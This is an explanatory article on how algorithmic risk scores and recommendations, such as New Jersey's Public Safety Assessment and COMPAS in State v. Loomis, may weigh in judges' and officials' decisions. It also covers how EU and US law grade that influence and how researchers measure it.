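# The role of an AI output in a human decision: how it may influence the outcome and when the decision-maker may ignore it

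## Scores, recommendations and decisions: the basic distinctions

Courts and public agencies use software to help decide individual cases. One program estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date, another sorts visa applications into simple and complex ones, and a third drafts rulings. A program's output is whatever it produces in a case. The decision-maker is the judge or official with the legal authority to decide that case.

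This arrangement raises the questions of how far the output may count in the decision and when the decision-maker may ignore it. An output is a waste of money if it never changes a decision, but if it always determines the decision, it has in effect replaced the person the law appointed. Saying that a human decides, as officials usually do, answers neither question. Understanding why requires knowing the steps between the data and the order.

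### From recorded facts to a score

In August 2017 police in Camden, New Jersey, arrested Jonathan Mercedes on two sets of charges. One arose from a road-rage shooting the month before, and the other from 349 bags of heroin in the car he was driving. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's opinion in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) describes both files in unusual detail. For each, a pretrial services officer used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool for decisions about release before trial, to prepare a report.

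A score is a number or category that estimates something. The PSA yields three: one for the chance that a released person misses a hearing, one for the chance of a new arrest, and one for the chance of an arrest for a violent offense. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, from the project that supports the tool, lists the nine factors behind them:

- age at the current arrest
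- a violent current offense
- a charge already pending at the time of the arrest
- a prior misdemeanor conviction
- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a missed court date in the past two years
- an older missed court date
- a prior sentence to incarceration

The calculation leaves out everything else, including employment, family and the strength of the evidence. Each factor is worth points, and the totals convert to two scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6, one for missed hearings and one for new arrests, and to a yes-or-no flag for violence.

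The arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand, although Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to do so, for fear of slips. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) reproduce the scores in Mercedes's drug case exactly:

| Recorded fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior conviction of any kind | 1 | – | 1 |
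| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| One prior violent conviction | – | 1 | 1 |
| One missed date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Older missed dates | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| **Points without a pending charge** | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Score without a pending charge** | 4 | 4 | no flag |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
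| **Points with a pending charge** | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| **Score with a pending charge** | 5 | 6 | no flag |

The incarceration entry is inferred from the reported scores, because the other entries alone do not add up to them. In the shooting case there was no pending charge, so both scores were 4. The current offense was violent, which added two violence points, enough to raise the flag.

In 2026, the New Jersey Judiciary gave state legislators figures on defendants whom judges had released in the court years 2021 to 2023. Fewer than 12 percent of those with a new-arrest score of 1 faced a new charge while on release, compared with more than 61 percent of those with a score of 6. A little over 17 percent of defendants with the violence flag faced a new violent charge, compared with about 8 percent of the rest. The scores and the flag therefore separate defendants into groups with different rates,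 but a judge cannot tell from them which members of a group will offend, and most people with the violence flag faced no new violent charge.

### From the score to a recommendation

Whether a 61 percent chance of a new charge justifies jail, an ankle monitor or a monthly phone call depends on how much risk a community will accept and how much liberty it will take away to reduce that risk. No amount of data about past defendants can settle this. A recommendation, meaning a proposed course of action, therefore contains a policy choice that a score does not. That choice is part of the decision framework, the table or set of rules that turns scores and other facts, such as the charge, into a recommendation.

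New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps. The first is to compute the PSA scores. The officer then checks the charge, and the result is "No Release Recommended" if it is murder, a crime that carries a life sentence, or one of a list of firearm offenses. The result is the same for defendants who score 6 on either scale, or who have both a violence flag and a violent charge. It is also the same for a further list of charges, including carjacking and first-degree robbery, whatever the scores. Only defendants who clear these checks, and who did not already have two earlier arrests pending, reach the grid that combines the two scores. On that grid, a score of 4 on both scales gives monitoring level 2, which means one phone call and one meeting a month. Later steps raise the level for some serious charges, and the last step lowers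 certain recommendations where the law does not permit detention for the offense.

The framework can change while the prediction stays the same. *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2022), a directive from the administrative head of the state's courts, put into effect a new statute that required a no-release recommendation for specified gun charges. In November 2024, the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) responded to a law creating the crime of home invasion burglary with a revised framework that added the crime to the charges that lead to a no-release recommendation. Neither change affected the scores produced by a defendant's nine factors. The charge can also outweigh the best possible scores, as it did for Hassan Travis, whose appeal the court heard together with Mercedes's.

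Some people who work with the PSA would not let a framework recommend detention at all. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells local policy teams to leave detention out of the grid because state law and a hearing should settle it first. The guide also avoids the word "recommendation" and refers instead to "presumptive" conditions, which are a starting point for the judge. It notes that a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, a gap for which many places add guidance. Two courts can therefore run the same tool on the same facts and give one judge "No Release Recommended" and the other a list of release conditions.

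### The hearing and the order

Both of Mercedes's reports recommended against release, and the prosecutor asked for detention. At a hearing on August 18, 2017, the judge denied the request and ordered release on level 3 monitoring, with alternating phone and in-person contact. He also barred Mercedes from contacting the shooting victim. The judge formally departed from the recommendation twice, but in different ways.

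In the shooting case he accepted the calculation, and observed that the recommendation came from the framework, not the scores. He gave most weight to doubts about the identification of Mercedes as the gunman, and some to family ties. This was an override, which is a decision that goes against the recommendation.

In the drug case, the judge questioned an input. The report counted the shooting as a "pending charge", but police first arrested Mercedes for it in the same stop that led them to the heroin, so he was not on release in the shooting case at the time of the alleged drug offense. The Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed that the charge did not meet the tool's definition, and suggested that a wrong arrest date on the complaint may have caused the mistake. Without that entry, the scores fall from 5 and 6 to 4 and 4, and under the current framework the recommendation falls from no release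 to level 2 monitoring. This was a correction, which means fixing a wrong input or calculation so that the tool's own rules give a different output. A clerk who compared the printed recommendation with the order would record a second override, even though the judge had released a man the tool would have recommended for release if it had been filled in correctly. The judge could spot the error because the report showed the factors as well as the totals.

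Neither step proves the judge was right. The Supreme Court sent the case back, partly because he had treated two drug convictions as one and apparently given little weight to a long history of missed court dates. Mercedes's release stayed on hold in the meantime.

Disregarding an output means giving it no weight, whichever way the decision goes. Suppose a judge leaves the report unopened and releases a defendant because the evidence is thin, and the report also recommends release. The judge has disregarded the output without overriding it. Another judge may study a report carefully and then override it. Everyday usage blurs this distinction. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, for example, describes judges as free to "disregard" recommendations that seem too strict or too lax, which is override as defined here. The agreement rate, the share of cases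 in which decision and recommendation match, does not distinguish the two judges' habits, because it leaves out the reasons for a match or mismatch.

In 2026, New Jersey legislators confused a recommendation with a decision when they asked how many defendants had faced charges under the gun amendments and "thus" been denied release. The New Jersey Judiciary replied that the amendments bind the officers who write recommendations and leave the decision with the judge. Its preliminary count for one court year found 146 charges under the listed gun statutes that made a defendant eligible for detention, 74 of them against defendants whom judges detained. The count covers charges, not people, and does not show how often prosecutors asked for detention, but it does indicate that detention was far from automatic.

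### The same steps in a visa office

Canada's immigration department runs software over visitor visa applications before an officer opens them. Its output is a category, based on recorded facts such as travel history. In remarks on openparliament.ca, which publishes parliamentary debates, Canada's immigration minister gave the example of a person who has visited many times and always followed the rules. That application counts as a simple case and goes to someone who can process it quickly. A file with a security flag goes through the ordinary, slower assessment. The sorting rules are the counterpart of New Jersey's framework, and subject experts vet them against the law, according to other testimony on openparliament.ca. An officer makes the final decision. The system neither refuses applications nor recommends refusal, according to the department's 2022 announcement, reposted in One Canada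 Visa's *IRCC* (2022).

If the software sorts an applicant's file into the complex group and an officer then refuses the application, the officer had no recommendation to override. If the software relied on a wrong entry, such as a visa overstay that never happened, the remedy would be a correction. But the immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media (*Canada says a human always decides your visa*) that applicants have no formal way to challenge the category, and that the records they can obtain do not show whether automated sorting played a role. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared the department's published impact assessment with thousands of Reddit posts by applicants and found people guessing at bank balance thresholds from other people's results.

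Whether the category sways officers is disputed. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, cites internal figures that suggest officers spend under two minutes on each application, and argues that a high-risk label leads them to look for reasons to refuse. That would be automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other evidence should have changed the decision. The department says its tools do not make or alter decisions. No independent review has tested either claim for this system. Sorting can also affect how quickly applications are processed, even if it doesn't influence the officer's judgment. In testimony on openparliament.ca (2023) about an automated tool in the same department, auditors reported that only applications that met the tool's criteria had moved faster, because the department had not yet reassigned the freed staff to the remaining applications.

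### What the tool has, and what the human adds

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judging, provide a notation that keeps these elements apart. Let $Y$ be the outcome to predict, such as a missed court date. The machine's prediction uses recorded facts $X$ and nothing else:

$$\widehat{Y}_M = f(X)$$

A human's prediction can draw on more:

$$\widehat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

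Here $U$ stands for relevant facts that the data do not capture, and $\varepsilon$ for noise, such as the judge's own fatigue, that carries little or no information. The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how the machine and the human turn information into a prediction. In Mercedes's case, $X$ was the nine factors, while his ties to his young child belonged to $U$. Human judgment can help by taking account of $U$, but it can also be swayed by $\varepsilon$, and the two are harder to separate than the symbols suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place expressions of remorse in $U$ and demeanor in $\varepsilon$, yet a judge infers remorse largely from demeanor. Determining whether a given cue helps requires evidence about $Y$.

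The decision, $D$, is a further step because it may serve aims other than prediction. A sentencing judge may imprison someone who seems unlikely to reoffend, either because the crime deserves punishment or to deter others. An observer therefore cannot infer the judge's forecast from the sentence. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, and it also arises before trial. The judge in the shooting case gave the most weight to the weakness of the evidence, which is not a forecast of what Mercedes would do if released. A judge whose decision conflicts with a score does not necessarily think the score is wrong.

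The notation also defines influence as the difference between $D_{H+M}$, the decision made with the output, and $D_H$, the decision the same person would have made without it. Only one of these decisions is made in a given case, so influence is much harder to establish than agreement.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools now in use rely on older statistical methods, so $f$ is fairly simple. The PSA's weights, for instance, appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world crime risk tool built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A language model can produce a draft ruling that already includes reasons, whereas a score leaves the judge to find them.

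### Why "a human decides" is not an answer

Saying that a human decides identifies who signs the order, but not how much weight the output may carry. In April 2018, a New Jersey court rule allowed a recommendation against release to serve as sufficient evidence for pretrial detention. On May 1, the Supreme Court of New Jersey removed that language. Judges made the detention decisions before and after the change, but the weight they were permitted to give the output was different.

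The phrase also doesn't clarify when a decision-maker may ignore the output. A judge who adopts every recommendation within a minute and a judge who never opens the report both satisfy it. New Jersey law rules out the second practice through a separate provision, which requires judges to consider the recommendation and to explain why when they do not follow it.

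## Degrees of influence that the law distinguishes

Lawmakers and courts together use at least six terms for how much an AI output counts in a decision, from background information to sole basis. The terms come from separate laws with separate aims, and no statute ranks them. The easiest way to see how they differ is to apply them all to one case.

### Hassan Travis's detention

Early on November 6, 2016, several people in Newark, New Jersey, told police that two young men had robbed them. One man said that the robbers had taken $25 from him and shot at him three times, though nobody was hurt. Fingerprints on his car matched Hassan Travis, and three months later that man picked Travis out of a photo array. Travis denied any part in the crime and turned himself in the following June. He had no convictions, pending charges or missed court dates, and he scored 1 out of 6 on both PSA scales.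 But his charges included first-degree robbery, which was enough for a recommendation against release.

According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey, the judge ordered detention on six grounds: the seriousness of the charges, the fingerprints and identification, Travis's background, the recommendation, his motive to flee, and the danger he posed. The recommendation added almost nothing new because it reflected only the robbery charge, which the judge had already counted under seriousness, motive to flee and danger.

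The table applies each legal term to this hearing, changing the judge's reasoning as needed.

| Term | Meaning | Travis's hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Background information | The output organizes facts or law but does not assess the person | Software retrieves Travis's court record and the release statute, with no score or recommendation |
| One factor among several | The decision-maker may weigh the output with other grounds | The judge weighs the recommendation with the fingerprints, Travis's job and his clean record |
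| Material influence | The output affects the substance of the decision, and so its outcome | The other grounds are evenly balanced, and the recommendation tips the judge toward detention |
| Substantial factor or principal basis | The output is an important or main ground, though definitions vary | The judge detains Travis mainly because of the recommendation and cites the fingerprints as support |
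| Sufficient evidence | The law allows the output to carry the decision without further evidence | The prosecutor submits the recommendation and nothing else, and the judge may order detention |
| Sole basis | The output alone suffices, and no other ground supports the decision | The judge finds every other ground too weak and detains Travis on the recommendation alone |

The order is rough because the terms measure different things. "Sufficient evidence" concerns what the law permits, "material influence" concerns what the output changes, and "sole basis" concerns which reasons remain without it. An output can fit two rows at once. At Travis's real hearing, a court rule made the recommendation sufficient evidence, but it wasn't the sole basis because the judge had five other grounds. It is unknown whether the recommendation had a material influence. The Supreme Court later described the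 case as a close call, and a small influence is most likely to change the result in a close case.

Even background information can change an outcome, for instance if the software retrieves an old conviction and misses the order that overturned it.

### *State v. Loomis*: a factor, but not the determinative one

The best-known American ruling on the middle of this scale is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement left the judge free to consider them.

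The presentence report, which gives a judge background on the offender, included an assessment from a tool called COMPAS. The tool uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it weighed the answers. They could see some of the answers, since the report listed 21 questions with entries such as 12 earlier arrests.

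The presentence report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history (including his record on supervision) and the risk assessment. The sentence was six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

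Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, the score described a group and not him, and the tool took gender into account. The justices rejected all three arguments. In their view he could verify the answers and dispute the scores, a judge who weighed the scores with other information still gave him an individual sentence, and using gender made the predictions more accurate. But they limited what judges may do with the tool. A judge may treat the score as a relevant factor in:

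- diverting low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative
- assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community
- setting the conditions of probation and supervision, and responding to violations

A judge may not use the COMPAS score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe. The court's main reason was that COMPAS predicts reoffending and identifies treatment needs, while a sentence also serves to punish and deter.

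The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. Deciding that an offender can live safely in the community is often the same as deciding against prison, so the distinction between them depends on the word "determine", which the majority did not define. The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that the distinction would work in practice. He told ProPublica, in a report published by Urban Milwaukee as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that all else being equal, a high score would make an offender much less likely to get a minimum sentence or avoid prison.

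The court added two safeguards. The judge must explain which factors other than COMPAS independently support the sentence. And every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list the limits on its use and warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
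- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares offenders with a national sample, no one has yet checked it against a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The intended users were corrections staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing judges.

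A judge who reads these warnings still does not know whether to discount a score of 9 slightly or ignore it. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, makes this criticism and adds that judges lack the information to work out the discount themselves. It also predicts that judges will anchor on the score, so that their own estimates shift toward it even if they doubt it. That prediction rests on general research about how people use numbers, not on a test of the Wisconsin warnings. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She acknowledged that the justices had struggled to understand COMPAS and that counsel could answer few of their questions.

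After Loomis challenged his sentence, the sentencing judge said that it would have been "exactly the same" with no mention of COMPAS, and that the scores had only reinforced a conclusion drawn from other facts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this, found that the judge had given the assessment little or no weight, and upheld the sentence.

### Green's objection, and a reply

If the score made no difference, it is hard to see why the judge should have had it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, turned this into an argument against the whole ruling. As set out by Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

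1. The court approved of COMPAS because it expected risk assessments to help judges reach better sentences.
2. A tool can improve sentences only if some of them come out differently from how they would have without it.
3. If the score changes no sentence, it brings no benefit, and there is no reason to use it.
4. If the score does change a sentence, it helps determine that sentence, which the court said it must not do.

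On this view, the court cannot have both the benefit and the limit. Green adds that judges could not keep to the limit even if it were coherent, because people often defer to automated advice without noticing.

The first two premises are sound. The third needs a small qualification, since a score that changes no outcome might still save time or help a judge explain a decision, although nobody defended COMPAS on those grounds in *Loomis*. The fourth premise is the weak one because it moves from "helps determine" to "determinative". A factor that could never produce a result alone is not decisive, but it can still matter by changing the result in some cases.

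A simple model makes the difference visible. Suppose a judge chooses prison when the grounds for it reach a threshold $t$. The score contributes $s$, which lies between 0 and a maximum $m$, and all other grounds together contribute $a$. The judge chooses prison when

$$a + s \ge t$$

The score can change the outcome only when the other grounds fall short of the threshold by no more than $m$:

$$t - m \le a < t$$

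Suppose the threshold for prison is 10 points and the tool's score can contribute at most 3. An offender whose other grounds add up to 8 goes to prison if the score contributes 3 and gets probation if it contributes 1. An offender whose other grounds add up to 4 gets probation whatever the score. The tool therefore changes some sentences, and improves them if it is accurate, but its score alone is never enough for a prison sentence. In the first case, prison requires both the high score and the seriousness of the crime. Judges don't add up points like this, but the model shows that using the score can be beneficial even when its weight is limited.

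Chief Justice Patience Roggensack drew a similar distinction in a separate opinion, which she wrote because the majority had used "consider" and "rely on" interchangeably. She would allow a court to consider COMPAS by weighing it along with other factors, but in her view relying on it, in the sense of depending on it, would violate due process.

The score can still influence a sentence that other factors must independently support. Several sentences can be defensible on the same facts, and "support" can mean only that a sentence would be lawful without the score, even if the judge would then have chosen a different one. The score can therefore help the judge choose among defensible options, so requiring independent support does not have to make it redundant and bring back Green's dilemma. Wisconsin's ban on using the score to set severity removes much of that choice, leaving mostly diversion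 from prison and the conditions of supervision.

The reply defends the rule better than it defends the court's decision in Loomis's case. The justices upheld his sentence largely because the score had changed nothing, so they gave no example of a permitted influence. A sentencing judge could reasonably conclude that it is safest to mention the score and then deny that it mattered. The model also assumes that $m$ stays small. No one measured $m$ in Loomis's case, and the only evidence was the judge's own account, given after the sentence was challenged. Green's doubts about how well people know what influenced them apply to that account.

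### Sufficient evidence: the rule in Travis's case

New Jersey once gave an output far more weight than Wisconsin allowed. The state's bail reform statute presumes release for every charge except murder and crimes that carry a life sentence, for which it presumes detention. To overcome the presumption of release, a prosecutor must show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough.

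Most members of the committee that drafted the court rules wanted a longer list of such crimes, partly to avoid lengthy hearings. Over the objections of the Public Defender and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a majority proposed a rule about evidence instead of using a court rule to add the crimes the statute had left out. The state's Supreme Court adopted the proposal. Under this rule, a judge could treat a recommendation against release as prima facie evidence against the presumption, meaning evidence that is enough to overcome it unless the other side rebuts it. The judge could also treat the recommendation as "sufficient evidence" for detention.

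Combined with the decision framework, this rule meant that a charge of first-degree robbery could by itself be enough for detention, although the statute set a presumption of release for that charge. Travis's lawyers argued that the rule had replaced this presumption with a presumption of detention.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot justify detention by itself, unless the statute presumes detention for that charge. It replaced the disputed wording in the rule with a reference to the factors in the statute, which include the recommendation. The court dismissed Travis's appeal as moot, without deciding whether his detention was right, because he had pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery before it ruled. It considered the rule anyway because the problem would recur. In 2017 the state's judges ruled on 14,016 detention motions and granted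 57.4 percent of them.

In New Jersey, the recommendation went from being sufficient evidence to being one factor among several, though judges still "may rely heavily on it" as part of their overall analysis. Roggensack would not let Wisconsin judges rely on COMPAS at all. The two positions are closer than this wording suggests, because both courts require the judge to look at other grounds. There is also a reason to give a prediction more weight before trial, since pretrial detention depends on the risk of flight, danger or obstruction, while a sentence has to serve purposes that no risk score addresses.

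The prosecution had suggested keeping the old standard for recommendations that result from high scores. The justices preferred one clear rule and did not decide whether such a recommendation could ever be enough. They also let detained defendants ask for a new hearing only if the judge had relied solely on a charge-based recommendation. If the judge had relied on any other reason as well, the detention order stayed in force, even, it seems, if that reason was the seriousness of the same charge.

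Justice Barry Albin agreed with the ruling but pointed out that the framework still recommended detention for crimes where the statute presumes release. He hoped the court would reconsider it, but the 2024 version still recommends detention for first-degree robbery.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

European data protection law addresses the highest degree of influence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. Green identified an obvious loophole in such rules. Read literally, they stop applying as soon as a person plays even a nominal part. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21).

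SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and supplies the score to banks, which decide whether to lend. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

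The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read the word "decision" broadly and took into account the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. It was also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could then keep its method secret on the ground that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain the method because it had never seen it.

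SCHUFA can therefore produce such scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as explicit consent or a law that authorizes the practice and protects the people affected. The Court left the German court to examine whether German law validly authorized the practice.

"Draws strongly" falls somewhere between principal basis and sole basis, and the Court set no percentage. It considered how closely the bank's answer followed the score, not whether a bank employee had signed the refusal. The equivalent measure for New Jersey would be how often judges detain people when the framework recommends detention. The 57.4 percent figure does not measure this, because it covers motions whatever the recommendation was. The GDPR would not govern a criminal court, although a separate EU directive places similar restrictions on law enforcement. It is also uncertain how far the Court's reasoning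 applies when one public agency both calculates the score and makes the decision. The concern about secrecy is weaker there, because that agency has the method and can explain it.

### Material influence in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold than the GDPR because its test for material influence helps decide which systems must meet extra requirements, whereas *Loomis* and Article 22 of the GDPR restrict how a decision-maker may use an output. High-risk systems may still be used if they meet requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives some affected people a right to an explanation.

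Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, in eight areas that include public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Article 6(3) then provides a way out, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls a filter. The provider, meaning the body that develops or markets the system, may exempt it if it meets at least one of four conditions. The draft explains each condition with examples:

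- **A narrow procedural task.** Software may sort visa documents into fixed folders or mark exact duplicates. It may not rank them by value or label them "useful" and "less useful".
- **Improvement of completed human work.** Software may flag contradictions in a finished decision, but may not propose a substantially different one.
- **Detection of decision-making patterns.** Software may compare completed benefits decisions with earlier ones, but may not replace or influence them without proper human review.
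- **A preparatory task.** Software may find the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim, but may not evaluate the claim.

All four conditions rest on the idea of material influence. A system lacks material influence if it has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of this idea.

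Under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so having a person make the decision or sign off at the end cannot by itself make a high-risk system low-risk. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

The draft's line between preparing a decision and influencing it is especially important for courts and agencies. An output that gives an official general supporting information can be preparatory. If the system is meant to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission considers that it "plays a decisive role" and cannot be preparatory. "Decisive" here requires much less influence than "determinative" did in Wisconsin. A COMPAS score that a judge weighs lightly against ten other facts would pass the *Loomis* test but still play a decisive role under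 the draft.

That overstates what happens in a courtroom, since some judges ignore recommendations, but it makes more sense as a rule for classifying products. The provider has to classify a system before anyone has used it in a decision, and so has to go by the system's intended task. As a result, some systems with little real influence will have to meet the full requirements.

The degree of influence hardly matters for risk scores, because a system that profiles people cannot use the filter at all. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate personal aspects such as reliability or behavior, and a prediction that Travis would miss a hearing fits that description. A provider could not avoid this rule by splitting the system, because the draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system. If the Act applied in New Jersey and covered a points table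 as simple as the PSA, a provider could not present the scores and the decision framework as two harmless products. Canada's visa-sorting software would probably fail the filter too, because it evaluates applications, even though it doesn't recommend refusals.

The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission's reading. The line between preparing a decision and influencing it could still change, since the consultation on the draft closed on July 23, 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

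The Act's main high-risk requirements will also apply later than planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act just before the original start date of August 2, 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the requirements now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a court or benefits office in the EU can use a system that materially influences decisions without meeting these requirements, though Article 22 of the GDPR and national law still apply.

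### Substantial factor and principal basis in the United States

Two American instruments also use influence to decide which systems need extra care, but with different thresholds. Colorado's artificial intelligence act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that make a consequential decision, such as one about access to essential government services, or are a "substantial factor" in making one. The definition of that phrase was less demanding than it sounds, since an AI output qualified if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This test is close to material influence but weaker in one respect, because the output did not have to change the outcome. The legislature later postponed the act, and the 2024 wording may not be the law in force today.

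The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, chose a higher threshold. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 treats AI as high-impact when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on rights or safety. The word "a" allows more than one principal basis, so the output need not outweigh everything else. But an agency could argue that a score its staff consult briefly among many documents is not a principal basis. That argument would have been much harder to make under Colorado's definition.

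Neither instrument covers a state detention hearing, but Travis's case shows how much their wording matters. The recommendation against him was plainly capable of altering the outcome of a close case, so it would have met Colorado's 2024 definition without any inquiry into the judge's reasoning. Someone deciding whether it was a principal basis would have to rank it against the fingerprints, the identification and the violence of the robbery, but the judge listed all six grounds without ranking them.

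## Measuring how far an output changes decisions

The recommendation's influence on the decision to detain Hassan Travis depends on what the judge would have decided without it. The judge did not rank the six grounds for detention, and a ranking would not have shown that influence.

### Why agreement is not influence

Suppose judges decide 100 cases after seeing a tool's recommendation, and 70 of their decisions match it. Those 70 matches don't show how much the tool changed the decisions, because the judges also see the charge and criminal record on which the recommendation is based. They might have matched it in 62 cases without seeing it. The net change in agreement would then be 70 − 62 = 8 cases.

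Eight is not necessarily the number of decisions that the output altered. It may have drawn some decisions toward the recommendation and driven others away, perhaps because a judge who finds the tool too harsh reacts against it. The same totals could arise like this:

| | Matches, with the output | Does not match, with the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would have matched without it** | 59 | 3 | 62 |
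| **Would not have matched without it** | 11 | 27 | 38 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Here the output changed 14 decisions, 11 toward the recommendation and 3 away from it. If each case has only two possible results, the totals of 62 and 70 are consistent with anywhere from 8 to 68 changed decisions. For 68 to change, all 38 mismatches would have to become matches and 30 of the 62 matches would have to become mismatches. A real court is unlikely to come near that number, but it can't be ruled out from the agreement rates alone.

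Agreement can also rise when the tool changes and the people do not. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software that recommends whether to detain or release people it arrests. Officers overrode nearly 22 percent of its recommendations in the first year, according to Vice, and the rate fell to 7.6 percent after ICE altered the algorithm in 2014. The override rate alone does not show whether officers became more deferential or the recommendations moved closer to what officers were already doing.

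A single case file, however complete, does not show whether an output influenced the decision either. It may show that the judge opened and quoted the report, but it contains no decision made without the report. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, but there was no sentencing without COMPAS to compare it with. Researchers can estimate influence better from many cases if they can find comparable ones in which the decision-maker saw no output or a different one.

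### Three ways to supply the missing decision

The cleanest design is to choose at random the cases in which the decision-maker can see the output. Apart from that access, the two groups of cases differ only by chance, so the decisions in one group show roughly what would have happened in the other. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial, with a sample of 4,681, at an American county's child protection agency. On weekday mornings, teams of about six social workers reviewed new reports of abuse or neglect and chose roughly 30 percent of the families for a visit from an investigator. For a random subset of families, the teams could also open a tool that scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care. Opening the tool was optional, but the teams did so in at least 73 percent of decisions.

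The teams investigated the same overall share of families with the tool as without it, but they chose different families. An auditor who checked only the overall share would have concluded that the tool did nothing. Among children in the group with the tool, hospitalizations for injuries were 29 percent lower. The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so comparing scores with decisions would also have missed the tool's effect. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score, which summed up the family's history, left the teams more time for the new allegation and for questions such as which adult had custody.

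Random assignment is rare in courts, and many studies instead compare decisions before and after a tool arrives. This method can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. If a court adopts a tool in the month a new bail law takes effect, a drop in detention could come from either. A meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, pooled 22 observational studies and found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, where a ratio below 1 means that the outcome was less common with a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean that an incarceration rate of 50 percent fell to about 39 percent, which would be a large effect if the estimate were reliable. However, Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of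 bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

A comparison group makes the before-and-after method more convincing. If sentences change for offenders who receive a score but not for offenders who never receive one, a general shift in the courts is less likely to explain the change.

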